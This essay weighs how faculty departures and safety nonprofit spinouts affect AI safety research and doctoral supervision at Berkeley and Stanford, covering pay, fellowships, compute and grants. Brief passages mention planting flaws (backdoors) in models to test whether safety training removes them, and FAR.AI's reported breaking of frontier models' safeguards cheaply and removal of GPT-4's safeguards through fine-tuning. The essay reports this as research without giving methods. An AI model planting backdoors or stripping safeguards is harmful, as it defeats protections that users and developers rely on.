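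A student could instead plant a flaw in the finished model by training it on another ten million tokens. That takes about 80 minutes of chip time, split across several chips because one doesn't have enough memory. The student can then test whether safety training removes the flaw, try again with a different flaw, and have results within a week. But the student can't find out this way whether a much more capable closed model would hide the flaw better.

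Universities do sometimes manage full training runs. Marin 32B, an open model from a collaboration led from Stanford, is about this size. In Switzerland, two universities and the national supercomputing center trained Apertus, a language model whose data and development process are public. Schneier and Sanders want other countries to copy this arrangement, but that would not close the gap with industry. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on AI in 2025 and were on course to spend $650 billion in 2026. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago concludes that few universities can afford the fixed costs of this kind of research, and that public compute may now matter as much as traditional research subsidies.

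Spinouts can make up for a shortage of compute, but like universities, they have to ask the labs for access to unreleased models. Someone who leaves Berkeley to study those models would therefore most likely join a frontier lab if FAR.AI and Transluce didn't exist.

Theoretical work like ARC's costs universities little to support, and a theorist at ARC could in principle do much the same research as a professor. But ARC's founder and its present head both came from OpenAI, so their realistic alternative was a job at a company.

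### What the money can explain

Pay makes it harder for universities to keep people. In 2015 dollars, annual pay for the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million later, while pay for the top 1% in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Among comparable people, the industry premium at the top grew to about $1.5 million, five times its 2001 level, according to the Becker Friedman Institute.

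Few new graduates earn anything like that. BFI offers a better guide for an ordinary researcher: it reports that people who moved from universities to industry gained 63% in earnings relative to similar people who moved between universities. On an academic salary of $150,000, that would be an extra $94,500 a year. Many people would leave for that, and many others would accept the lower salary so they could choose their own problems. But the data stop before ChatGPT, and offers have grown since. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years.

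Nonprofit pay is harder to estimate, and there doesn't seem to be a good comparison for safety researchers. Nonprofits can't offer shares, which make up much of what a lab pays, and most depend on grants. Aiken and colleagues surveyed AI graduates before most of the spinouts existed and found that they disliked nonprofits' pay. A well-funded spinout could easily pay a new PhD more than a postdoc earns, and perhaps more than an assistant professor earns, but it is very unlikely to match a frontier lab.

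Nonprofit staff may have been more likely than lab staff to become professors otherwise, which would count against the refuge view that they would have joined labs. Anyone who could have gone to OpenAI and chose a nonprofit gave up a lot of money. That suggests they care more about independence or the mission than most of their classmates do, and people like that are also more likely to accept a professor's salary. On the other hand, a nonprofit could attract people who want to work on safety full-time and dislike teaching, grant writing and waiting for tenure. They would not be happy as professors at any realistic salary.

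### Falling confidence in academic careers

Young scientists have become less keen on academia even in fields where safety nonprofits hire nobody. For *Before the Exodus*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedical labs in March 2025, shortly after the new US administration began freezing and canceling research grants. They asked respondents how likely they were to stay in academia, and how likely they had thought it six months earlier. The share who considered it likely fell from 66% to 44%, according to Agarwal in *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*. The share who expected to stay in the United States fell from 93% to 72%.

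People who are upset about their prospects may remember the past as better than it was. About a quarter of the respondents had given phone interviews before the end of 2024, so the researchers checked for this by comparing what those people said then with what they later remembered. That makes the fall more credible, but it was a fall in intentions, and some people who plan to leave will stay.

The survey covers only biomedicine, where labs depend heavily on federal grants. Computer scientists have better outside options, so bad news about grants could push them out faster, or it could matter less because most of those willing to leave had already gone to companies. Academic employment is also not shrinking everywhere, since the number of tenure-track faculty at American colleges rose by 7% in 2025, the largest increase since at least 2016, according to Higher Ed Dive. The survey is mainly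 useful as a caution against blaming the spinouts for any drop in interest in academic careers at Berkeley or Stanford after early 2025.

### If the spinouts had never existed

Without the spinouts, almost as many doctoral students would have left academia. Of the 24 former doctoral students from CHAI and Dorsa Sadigh's group who did not become professors, only three are at spinouts, or four including Lawrence Chan at METR. Even if all four had become professors, the other 20 (83%) would still have left. That share could be lower only if the spinouts also changed the plans of people who never worked at one.

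The four would much more likely have taken roughly the same mix of jobs as their colleagues. Of the 13 CHAI graduates who are not at nonprofits, eight are at frontier labs, three are professors and two are at other firms. The same proportions among four people would put about 2.5 at frontier labs, 1 in a professorship and 0.5 at another firm. On this estimate, about 96% of the outflow would remain.

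The estimate could be too high or too low. All seven of CHAI's recent graduates who are not at nonprofits went to frontier labs. If they are the right comparison for Gleave, Hendrycks and Chan, the number of extra professors is close to zero. If people who choose nonprofits are more academic than their classmates, it could be two. A reasonable range is therefore zero to two extra professors from about a decade of graduates, with one as the best guess, though two would matter in a subject this small.

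An extra candidate doesn't always add a professor, because they may take a post that someone else would have filled. But 22% of assistant professor searches fail, so some leavers would have filled posts that were left empty. And when a department advertises in all areas, a strong safety candidate can win a post that would otherwise have gone to another subject, so safety supervision could gain a whole post even if the university's total stayed the same.

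For sitting professors, the answer depends on what Steinhardt would have done without Transluce. If he had stayed at Berkeley full-time, the two universities would have lost 3.5 positions' worth of safety supervision since 2023 instead of four. If he had gone to a frontier lab and stopped taking students, as the earlier estimate assumes for Dragan, they would have lost 4.5. He worked at OpenAI before founding Transluce, so a move to a lab is a real possibility. But staying at Berkeley seems somewhat more likely, because he has kept his group there going while running a nonprofit, which suggests that he values it.

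## What students lose when supervisors leave

Suppose a Berkeley professor normally teaches one safety course a year and has five doctoral students, admitting one each autumn and seeing each graduate after five years. In autumn 2026 the professor takes two years' leave to work at a frontier lab. The table compares a professor who stops supervising completely with one who continues half-time, admitting no student in 2026 but one in 2027.

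| | Complete stop | Half-time supervision |
|---|---|---|
| New students during the leave | 0 | 1 |
| Doctorates lost | 2 | 1 |
| Courses lost | 2 | 1 |
| Smallest size of the group | 3 | 4 |
| Group back to five students | Autumn 2032 | Autumn 2031 |

A group that stops completely takes four more years to recover, because the two missing students would have been there throughout. If the professor resigns in 2028 and a replacement starts in autumn 2029, the new group won't have five students until 2033.

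The four students already in the group have a more immediate problem. If the professor stops completely, they need another advisor, who may know little about their subject. If the professor works half-time, each student gets about five eighths of the attention they had before. Most students could probably manage with that for two years. Fortune reports that professors disagree about whether labs allow such arrangements less often than they did before ChatGPT. Bari of New York University thinks labs do allow them less often, because competition for talent is intense.

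Berkeley can give the unused places to other professors, but those students will probably study something else.

Students also lose somebody who can recommend them. In late 2025 MATS, the mentoring program, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. The interviewees put little weight on ordinary academic references, because every professor calls their students brilliant, but a lot on an assessment from a safety researcher they already knew. A professor who has moved to Google DeepMind can still write one for former students, but not for an undergraduate they never worked with.

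Fewer doctorates eventually mean fewer supervisors. About one in six of CHAI's known doctoral graduates became a professor, so losing two doctorates means losing, on average, a third of a future professor. Nithya Ruff, who chairs the Linux Foundation's board, argues that such losses compound, because the departing professor would have trained the next ten people. Her argument applies to researchers but much less to professors, because somebody else's student can usually take a missing professor's post. The loss of professors compounds only if the subject is growing quickly or the post goes to another subject.

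### What happened when AI professors left

The best evidence that departures harm students concerns startups. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2024), Gofman and Jin examined whether universities that lost AI professors later produced fewer founders of AI companies.

The sample of professors came from LinkedIn, partly through searches for 7,650 reviewers and committee members from the largest AI conferences. It included 4,086 people who were or had been on the tenure track. Of the 211 who left for industry between 2004 and 2018, 141 left academia completely and 70 kept a university post. Berkeley was one of the three universities that lost the most professors.

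For the students, Gofman and Jin used Crunchbase, a database of startups. They identified 504 people who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded AI companies. For each university and year, they calculated the share of AI professors who had left, and averaged it over the six years before a class graduated. They then estimated this equation:

ln(1 + founders) = year effect + university effect + β × share leaving + φ × department rank + error

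The university effect removes permanent differences between universities, such as Stanford's closeness to investors, and the year effect removes trends that all universities share. So β shows whether a university produces fewer founders than usual after losing more professors than usual.

For tenured professors, the coefficient β was about −2.6, so if the share leaving each year rises by two percentage points, the number of founders falls by about 5%. In a department with 25 AI professors, that increase in departures means three more professors leaving over six years.

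The effect on funding was larger. For this measure, Gofman and Jin looked at departures four to six years before graduation. In a department with about 28 AI professors, one extra tenured departure during those three years was associated with a 20% drop in the early funding that graduates' startups raised, or $1.66 million less than the average of $8.3 million.

Faculty departures hurt master's and doctoral students most and had no detectable effect on people with only a bachelor's degree. The effect was also stronger when professors left one of the top ten computer science departments, and when they worked on deep learning (neural networks with many layers), then a new and specialized subject. Departures of untenured professors made no detectable difference.

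Most of the harm came from departures four to six years before graduation, when many of the affected students had not yet enrolled. Students who overlapped with the professor had presumably already learned something. The timing also makes it less likely that professors simply took their best students with them, since they would have known the overlapping students best.

Gofman and Jin also looked for other causes. If a university or its city were in general decline, its graduates should have founded fewer software companies outside AI too, but they didn't. Good students might also have avoided universities that had lost professors, so they traced 424 AI doctoral students who won prestigious fellowships early in their degrees. They found no sign that fewer of these students enrolled after professors left. If the same is true of safety, Berkeley will still attract excellent doctoral students,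 but it will have fewer people to teach them about alignment.

It's doubtful that much else applies to safety. The study counts graduates who found companies, but those who join existing companies or become professors could also do excellent safety research. It also groups the 70 professors who kept a university post with the 141 who left, so it can't show how much part-time supervision helps. It doesn't cover moves to nonprofits. Departures weren't random, so an unmeasured cause could still explain part of the result.

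The 5% and 20% figures therefore can't be used to estimate how much safety research the two universities will lose. The study makes it plausible that specialized knowledge leaves with a professor, and that advanced students who arrive afterwards are most affected by its loss. If the delay is the same, the departures from Berkeley and Stanford between late 2023 and mid-2026 would mainly affect people graduating between about 2028 and 2032. In *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Gofman and Jin suggested studying what jobs the affected students got, but nobody seems to have done that for safety students.

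### Courses and doctoral places at Berkeley and Stanford

There is very little direct evidence from the two universities. Neither seems to publish doctoral admissions by research subject, so outsiders can't tell whether they admit fewer safety students than in 2023. There also don't seem to be any published surveys or accounts of students whose safety advisor left. The record of courses is more complete, but it still has gaps.

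| Term | University | Course or class | Who taught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Stanford | CS 120, on making AI safe | A lecturer listed as "Max", with guests |
| Spring 2025 | Berkeley | CS 294-280, one safety lecture | Dawn Song |
| Autumn 2025 | Berkeley | CS 294-196, one safety lecture | Dawn Song |
| Spring 2026 | Berkeley | Reading group on interpretability | Two professors and a doctoral student |
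| Spring 2026 | Stanford | CS 186, on AI systems as moral agents | Jared Moore and David Gottlieb |

As Stanford (2024) described it, CS 120 was a full technical course, with sessions on human preferences, attacks on AI systems, interpretability and how to supervise very capable AI. Max taught 13 of the 19 scheduled sessions. Moore, one of the guests, was co-teaching a course of his own by 2026. In *How to make a moral agent*, Moore and Gottlieb (2026) ask whether people can hold AI systems responsible or rely on them to make ethical decisions, questions closer to philosophy than to most research at CHAI.

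A statistics professor, a philosophy professor and a statistics doctoral student ran Berkeley's reading group, with no organizer from computer science (Fithian, Holliday and Richardson, *AI Interpretability*, 2026). A limited number of students could earn two units of credit by attending and completing a group project.

Song's two lectures are the clearest example of teaching that depended on someone who has since joined a company. According to the notes for the second, *Towards Building Safe & Secure Agentic AI* (2025), she covered misuse, malfunctions such as loss of control, and wider risks to privacy and copyright. Berkeley students can still watch the recording, as well as a whole course, *Understanding LLMs: Foundations and Safety*, whose co-teacher posted the videos in *UC Berkeley course on LLMs and ML safety*.

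Students do some of the teaching themselves. The Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative runs a student-led course and a research program. Open Philanthropy recommended a $227,000 grant for the group, according to Good Ventures, which funds many of Open Philanthropy's recommendations.

Five entries are far too few to show a trend, but they suggest that courses are easier to replace than supervision. A lecturer, a statistician or a group of undergraduates can teach an introduction to AI safety, but most of them couldn't supervise a doctorate in it.

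### Gleave's case for doctorates

Adam Gleave, who runs the spinout FAR.AI, argued in his March 2024 essay that people in AI safety undervalued doctorates. He thought a doctorate should be the default for anyone who wants to become a "research lead", meaning someone who comes up with research ideas, picks the good ones and eventually supervises others.

His argument is mostly about feedback. Testing a research idea can take six months, so someone working alone might test ten ideas in five years. An experienced mentor can often see at once that an idea is unpromising. A student who proposes one idea a week could get a mentor's opinion, with reasons, on about 250 ideas in the same five years. The mentor will sometimes be wrong, but the student still learns much faster.

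Gleave thinks universities are unusually good places to learn to do research. Professors in top departments have at least ten years' research experience, and their own reputations depend partly on their students doing well. Students have several years of funding and enough freedom to try two or more ambitious projects. Independent researchers usually have no regular mentor, and people hired to carry out someone else's research get little practice at choosing their own. He includes staff at safety nonprofits such as ARC and METR in the second group, because these organizations often have fixed research plans and fairly junior staff.

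He doesn't recommend a doctorate to everyone. Research engineers learn faster on a good team, and a job at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a weak doctoral program where nobody works on safety. He also admits that doctorates are hard on many students' mental health and don't teach them which results matter for safety.

People who hold the urgency view object that a doctorate takes too long. Gleave accepts this objection for people who expect transformative AI within five years, but says that on a ten-year timeline, half the time would remain for research. One commenter noted that "within ten years" could also mean next year. Another replied that research needn't be useful in every scenario, and that half the time might be enough if a doctorate made someone's research three times as good.

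A simple model shows when five years of training is worth the delay. Suppose transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, with a 50% chance that it arrives within *h* years, and that safety research counts only if it's done before AI arrives. Waiting five years leaves 2^(−5/h) of the expected research time, so the training has to make the research 2^(5/h) times as good to make up for the delay.

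| 50% chance of transformative AI within | Expected research time left after five years | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 71% | 1.4 times |
| 5 years | 50% | 2 times |
| 2 years | 18% | 5.7 times |

A threefold improvement is enough if *h* is more than about 3.2 years. The model undervalues doctorates because it assumes students do nothing useful for five years. A student with a safety advisor can work on safety from the start, which is another reason losing those advisors matters.

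A different commenter objected that many doctoral programs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and that almost any job is better preparation than working under a poor advisor. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such advisors, but he argued that students also learn from labmates, postdocs and reviewers, and that nearly any program will teach them to repeat an experiment and report how uncertain the result is. If he is right, a student whose advisor goes on leave loses a lot but still gets some value from the degree.

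One commenter who supported Gleave argued that only academia could produce good researchers in large numbers over the next few years, but that many of the academics willing to supervise safety students were moving to industry. This problem is now visible at Berkeley and Stanford. Someone else disagreed with the commenter and offered to bet that company labs would train many more alignment researchers than universities.

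That second prediction is plausible. Participants in the discussion said OpenAI and Anthropic often hired people without doctorates. One OpenAI employee with no undergraduate degree described getting direct mentoring from a manager and advice from many colleagues, but warned against generalizing from such an unusual case. A company can train excellent safety researchers this way. But it trains only the people it hires, on problems it chooses, and those without doctorates will find it very hard to become professors.

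### Fellowships as a substitute

Someone who can't find a safety advisor, or doesn't want to spend five years on a degree, can apply for a fellowship. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published and some unpublished evidence, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical safety fellowships this year. Many programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet the review also notes that many take fewer people than they have room for.

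About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made roughly 120 offers (MATS, 2026). A language model screened out clearly unsuitable applicants and helped score the rest. Mentors chose from the roughly 600 people who reached the last stage.

The summer program lasted 12 weeks. The autumn one ran for about 10, from September 28 to December 4, and MATS paid for housing, meals and travel. Fellows can continue for another 6 to 12 months on a stipend of $7,680 a month. MATS (2026) advertised that over 80% of fellows get an extension, but MATS's *Summer 2026* gives roughly 80% as the share of applicants for an extension who get one, so the share of all fellows could be lower.

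Measured in hours of research, the fellowships are a large substitute for the lost places. If 80% of 120 fellows stay for an extra nine months, one cohort does about 100 person-years of supervised work. By comparison, the estimated loss of four safety places a year at Berkeley and Stanford removes about 20 person-years from each entering class.

Many fellows also stay in the field. MATS has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, and reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded a safety organization or research team. MATS is prestigious, so the share who stay may well be lower for fellowships in general, especially short or remote ones.

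A voluntary survey of MATS alumni in 2025 drew 123 responses, probably from the more successful and engaged alumni. The cohorts of 106 respondents are known. About 56 of the 73 from earlier cohorts had published something since the program, compared with 12 of the 33 from the two latest, who had had much less time. Asked how MATS had helped, 32 people named research skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. So a fellowship can supply some of the recommendations that students lose when a professor leaves.

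A fellowship can't provide a doctorate, so a fellow who wants to become a professor still has to find an advisor afterwards. The published results don't show how many try. Fellowships can make up for much of the research that missing doctoral students would have done, but they do little to produce future university supervisors.

### The shortage of mentors

Fellowships also need mentors, who are scarce. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 said that plenty of talented juniors were entering the field, but too few senior researchers were available to supervise them. Even organizations with money couldn't grow quickly, because each senior person can supervise only so many juniors before quality suffers, so they hired people who needed almost no supervision. Some found that three-month fellowship projects were too short to show whether someone was independent or only worked well under close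 guidance.

MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, while a typical professor has four or five students. The comparison is rough, because mentoring one fellow for a summer takes far less time than supervising a thesis. Still, a program with nearly one mentor per fellow can't expand much without finding more senior people.

Many of its mentors work at frontier labs, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so a professor who moves to one of these companies can still help beginners. But students lose a supervisor who comments on their ideas every week for five years.

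AI may make the shortage worse. MATS's interviewees reported that experienced engineers got much more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code. The interviewees expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with "research taste", the ability to tell which projects are worth doing. Gleave thinks this is the skill a doctorate teaches best, but a student who started in autumn 2026 won't finish until about 2031, near the end of that period.

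Recruiting experienced people from other fields would be quicker, but it seems difficult. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in technology, law, policy and other work. They called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Few people from law or policy could supervise a thesis on neural networks. Some could become research managers, who are also in short supply. Research managers help researchers plan and finish their work, and don't need to be outstanding researchers.

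Four missing doctoral places a year are few compared with more than 2,000 fellows, but they matter more if the field is short of mentors. Of CHAI's 18 known graduates, at least six now run a research group or an organization, or manage research: the three professors, Gleave, Dan Hendrycks and Daniel Filan. At that rate, four fewer students a year would mean one or two fewer such people a year, starting around 2030. The loss is probably smaller, because people who can get into Berkeley might become good mentors without a doctorate. Gleave acknowledges that admissions may explain much of why doctoral graduates turn out well.

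## What the spinouts give back to the universities

Computing time is probably the most valuable thing the spinouts give universities. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Dan Hendrycks's nonprofit, lets some outside researchers use its cluster for free. The cluster has 256 Nvidia A100 chips, an older model than the H100, and a team that helps people use them, according to CAIS's *Compute Cluster*. By the end of 2024 it had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them that year, according to CAIS's *AISN #45* (2024).

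### Who has used the chips

CAIS lists 16 professors as examples of the people it supports, and four of them are at Berkeley or Stanford. It also names authors for 52 papers that used the cluster, mostly from 2023 and early 2024. Fifteen of these papers have at least one author who was then a professor at Berkeley or Stanford. Thirteen have a Berkeley professor and four have a Stanford professor, including two that have both.

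David Wagner, who works on computer security at Berkeley, co-wrote six of the 15 papers, and Dawn Song co-wrote five. Song's only co-author on those five among professors at the two universities was Sanmi Koyejo, who worked on two. Song and Koyejo have both since gone to Meta, so a third of the papers came from groups that may not be there to use the cluster in future.

Some of the papers would have existed anyway. Wagner and Song ran established groups that could probably have found chips elsewhere. Two of Wagner's papers are also about detecting malware and flaws in ordinary software, which many people wouldn't count as AI safety.

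The cluster suits some experiments much better than others. Planting a flaw in a finished model with 32 billion parameters, which takes about 80 minutes on an H100, would take about four hours on an A100. The cluster could in principle run more than 1,400 such experiments a day. But training such a model from scratch would occupy all 256 chips for about 14 months. (Both figures assume that each chip manages 1.25 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second.)

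Renting 256 chips for a year would cost about $3.4 million at an assumed $1.50 per chip-hour. If Berkeley and Stanford used a quarter of the cluster, in line with their share of the listed professors, they would get about $840,000 worth of computing a year. The real figure is probably lower, because CAIS's own researchers need chips too.

Access to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compute cluster has also become harder to get. In September 2025, CAIS was accepting new outside users only if they had a Schmidt Sciences grant for AI safety research. Its general application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, is closed; it was primarily for professors because capacity was limited. As of July 2026, new users still had to ask their principal investigator, the senior researcher in charge of their project, to contact an administrator, according to CAIS's *Getting Started*.

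The cluster is a poor substitute for a missing professor. A student whose advisor has left for a company would need someone else to request access, and that person might first need a Schmidt Sciences grant.

### Grants through FAR.AI

FAR.AI gives grants to academics and independent researchers. According to its *Programs* page, the money comes from a $12 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* dates that grant to June 2024.

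FAR.AI names four recipients but not the amounts they received. Nicholas Tomlin is at Berkeley, and the others are at UC Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich. Tomlin's project tries to explain the decisions of AI systems that outperform people, starting with games such as chess and Go. The subject suits a university because superhuman chess programs are free and run on an ordinary computer.

It's debatable whether FAR.AI should get credit for this money. Coefficient Giving could have paid the academics directly, as it did when it funded CHAI in 2016. FAR.AI's contribution is its judgment about whom to fund. That could be valuable, since Gleave and his colleagues do this kind of research and may notice a good project that a general grantmaker would miss. But FAR.AI has little time to evaluate proposals, so it considers only people nominated by experts with a strong track record. Someone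 at Berkeley who already knows those experts has an advantage over someone at a university with no safety group.

If a doctoral student costs about $100,000 a year in pay, fees and overhead, the $12 million fund would pay for 24 five-year doctorates. But those students would still need professors who know the subject, and Berkeley and Stanford are short of them.

### Research with Transluce and FAR.AI

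Hendrycks co-wrote only three of the 15 cluster papers by Berkeley and Stanford professors. CAIS therefore seems to lend the two universities machines much more often than it writes papers with their professors. Counting students would raise the number of joint papers a little. For example, Hendrycks and Scott Emmons, then a Berkeley doctoral student, co-wrote a paper testing whether AI systems behave ethically in complex environments.

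FAR.AI worked with Jacob Steinhardt before he had his own nonprofit. Its profile of him lists a March 2023 paper on the "tuned lens", a tool for seeing how a language model's prediction develops through the model's layers. Normally only the last layer produces a prediction of the next word. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the last layer's decoding step to earlier layers, but its results can be unreliable because those layers may store information in a different form.

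The tuned lens converts each layer's internal state *h* to *Ah + b*, using an *A* and *b* fitted to that layer, and then decodes the result. In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, it predicted the next word better than the logit lens and was less biased.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how a spinout and a university can divide the work. Arora and Wu, the lead authors, list both Transluce and Stanford as affiliations. The other two authors, Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, founded Transluce. In machine learning, the first authors usually run most of the experiments and the last ones supervise. If that happened here, two people with Stanford ties did most of the work and the nonprofit's founders directed it.

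The project was about finding the parts of a model that produce a particular behavior, such as choosing "are" after "The parents" but "is" after "The parent". Many researchers had assumed that individual neurons were too tangled to be useful for this. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the model's activity into cleaner pieces. Arora and colleagues went back to the neurons. They gave each one a score:

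score = (activity on the first sentence − activity on the second) × effect of that activity on the choice of verb

Then they kept the neurons with the highest scores, set the others to their average activity, and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behavior almost perfectly. In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changing these neurons' activity changed the answer.

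This should help university groups, because they can trace a model's reasoning without training a second network. The scoring method also needs only one backward pass, while the older method needed ten in these experiments.

But Stanford could have hosted the main experiments, because they used an open model with eight billion parameters, which fits on a single chip. Transluce's contribution was probably supervision and ideas, the same things students lose when a professor leaves.

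### Is FAR.AI's work too big for a university?

FAR.AI has become more cautious in claiming that its work suits neither universities nor companies. On its *Research* page, it now says that the work "may be" too large for academia and that companies often overlook it because it isn't immediately profitable.

FAR.AI tries many research ideas quickly, drops the less promising ones and puts more people on the rest. An employee can switch to a colleague's more promising project, which is hard for a student two years into a thesis.

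The claim clearly fits some of FAR.AI's projects. In February 2026 the European Commission's AI Office chose FAR.AI to lead a group of organizations studying whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The group has to supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. This work takes permanent staff, and much of it wouldn't count toward a thesis.

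Other projects look affordable for professors. In July 2026 FAR.AI reported breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, according to its *News* page. In 2023 it removed core safeguards from GPT-4 by training it on as few as 15 harmful examples. A small grant could cover attacks like these, though developing them takes skilled people and much more money than running them.

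FAR.AI also tests models for the companies that build them, so some of its work already has commercial customers. The gap it fills seems to have more to do with organization than cost. It can keep a team together to test each new model long after the first paper on the subject, which gets most of the academic credit.

### Visitors, workshops and an assistant

FAR.AI runs FAR.Labs, a shared workspace in downtown Berkeley that had 40 members in December 2023. Visitors can use it free for up to four weeks, and fees for longer memberships roughly cover its running costs. Members get desks, meeting rooms, seminars, lunch and dinner. Berkeley students already have desks and plenty of seminars, so the main attraction for them is probably meeting safety researchers who don't work at the university.

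The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) helps more directly. It employs an assistant for Stuart Russell, J.P. Gonzales, who handles administration, travel, events and public relations, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. If this saved Russell five hours a week, he could give five students an extra hour each. He probably spends some of that time on policy and public speaking instead, since Gonzales's job is to support Russell's advocacy as well as his research.

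FAR.AI's workshops bring academics together with people from companies, nonprofits and governments. More than 300 researchers attended its San Diego Alignment Workshop in December 2025, and over 200 people attended the London one in March 2026. CAIS holds smaller meetings, including one in August 2024 where 14 of the 20 participants were professors who specialize in hardware security. A meeting like that could draw professors from other subjects into AI safety, which would give the universities more supervisors in the field without hiring anyone.

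These events could also help companies recruit students who come to meet professors. Anca Dragan recruited for Google DeepMind in her 2023 talk.

### Do the hosts hire their guests?

Spinouts have good reason to recruit the students they work with. FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it would grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and support at least 20 fellows annually. The seven main safety supervisors at Berkeley and Stanford would normally produce about seven doctoral graduates a year, so FAR.AI's new posts alone could absorb two years' worth of graduates.

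So far there is little sign that the spinouts are draining Berkeley and Stanford. None of the 37 people in Berkeley's 2026 AI class named a safety nonprofit as their next employer. FAR.AI has hired engineers from companies, and Transluce's staff includes former Google DeepMind scientists and startup founders. Transluce also claims that it regularly competes with top AI labs for people and wins, which supports the refuge view, but it made this claim in a fundraising appeal.

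Arora and Wu are harder to classify. Both gave a Transluce email address for correspondence, which could mean that they were moving to the nonprofit or only interning there. In either case, Stanford would lose a student only if one of them left without finishing a doctorate, and a good internship could even give a student the publications needed for a faculty job.

### Who decides what gets studied

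Spinouts direct their help to universities according to their own priorities. CAIS lends chips for safety research and may turn down a project whose connection to safety is unclear. FAR.AI funds projects it considers important. A Berkeley group that relied on both would find it easier to study attacks on chatbots, for example, than a subject that interests neither organization.

The nonprofits also share funders. Coefficient Giving has paid for FAR.AI's grants, some of its own research and CHAI's launch. Schmidt Sciences supports FAR.AI, gave fellowships to Gleave and Song, and decides which new outside researchers can apply for CAIS's chips. If both philanthropies lost interest in a subject, a professor who worked on it could lose several sources of support at once. FAR.AI also receives money from a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so its independence from the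 labs depends partly on the terms of that funding.

Professors have always depended on outsiders' priorities, because government agencies and companies choose what to fund, just as spinouts do. A professor with tenure can also turn down a nonprofit's grant and keep the job. Money from a spinout makes a professor less independent only if it replaces money with fewer conditions. If the alternative is a grant from a frontier lab, the spinout's money probably makes the professor more independent.

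Unreliable support seems a bigger problem than control. In less than three years, CAIS's cluster went from supporting a wide range of academics to accepting new ones only through another funder. A doctorate takes about five years, so a student who had planned a thesis around applying to use the cluster in 2026 might have had to change the plan.

### Much of the help goes elsewhere

The spinouts never promised to give anything back to Berkeley and Stanford in particular. This table shows the two universities' share of the benefits that can be counted.

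| Benefit | Total | Berkeley or Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Professors CAIS lists as cluster users | 16 | 4 |
| Cluster papers with named authors | 52 | 15 |
| Recipients of FAR.AI grants | 4 | 1 |
| FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops, 2023–2026, by location | 7 | 1 in the Bay Area |
| University labs Transluce names as users of its Docent software | 2 | 0 |

The locations of FAR.AI's workshops are becoming less favorable to Berkeley and Stanford. FAR.AI plans to hold three Alignment Workshops a year instead of two and to reach more of Asia and the Global South. In September 2026 it scheduled a workshop in Massachusetts for researchers from Harvard, MIT and other universities, according to *FAR.AI is a research & education non-profit*.

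A quarter of the cluster's professors is still a large share for two universities. Some of the help that goes elsewhere reaches people Berkeley trained, such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now at MIT, who co-wrote two of the cluster papers. Docent, which analyzes records of what AI agents have done, has helped improve HAL, a set of agent tests that Sayash Kapoor worked on at Princeton. When Kapoor moves to Berkeley, his students may use Docent too.

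People who care about AI safety as a whole have little reason to mind where the chips and grants go, but a Berkeley dean might care a great deal, since the dean still has to find supervisors for the students there.

### Can they replace a professor?

The spinouts can replace the chips and grants a departed professor provided, and some of the teaching. CAIS published the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* in December 2024, and an online course based on it attracted 240 participants, far more than most graduate seminars. But the book is meant to be accessible to people outside machine learning, so it wouldn't replace a technical course for doctoral students, who also need someone to criticize their experiments.

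Supervision is much harder to replace. A free visit to FAR.Labs lasts at most four weeks, while a doctorate takes about five years. Researchers at CAIS or FAR.AI could co-advise a Berkeley student with a professor for the whole doctorate, but there seems to be no public record of any who do.

Transluce is in a better position because Steinhardt still has his Berkeley post and can supervise students. It isn't clear how many of them work with the nonprofit. His Berkeley paper with Alexander Pan and Lijie Chen, on training models to describe internal activity in words, is close to research that Transluce lists among its achievements, so a student could plausibly contribute to both. Such a student would get help from Transluce's engineers. But Steinhardt would be both the student's thesis advisor and the head of the organization that benefits from the thesis, so the student might find it hard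 to refuse a project that suited Transluce better than the student. A second professor on the thesis committee would reduce that risk.

Steinhardt also supervises people outside Berkeley. According to MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt*, fellows meet regularly with a mentor, individually and in groups, on projects such as improving Docent. These meetings help beginners, but Steinhardt might otherwise have spent some of that time with his doctoral students.

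If Transluce has halved his intake at Berkeley, his group will eventually have two or three fewer doctoral students than it would have had. To make up for this, Transluce would have to supervise two or three students from other groups about as closely as an advisor does, year after year. Arora and Wu may have been supervised about that closely while they worked on their paper. Transluce could therefore be giving back much of the supervision it takes from Berkeley, but in this case Stanford received it.

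Neither CAIS nor FAR.AI took a sitting professor from Berkeley or Stanford, so the universities lost less to them. Their chips and grants are a net gain for the universities unless Hendrycks or Gleave would otherwise have become a professor. Even then, that professor would have added about one doctoral student a year and might well have needed CAIS's chips.
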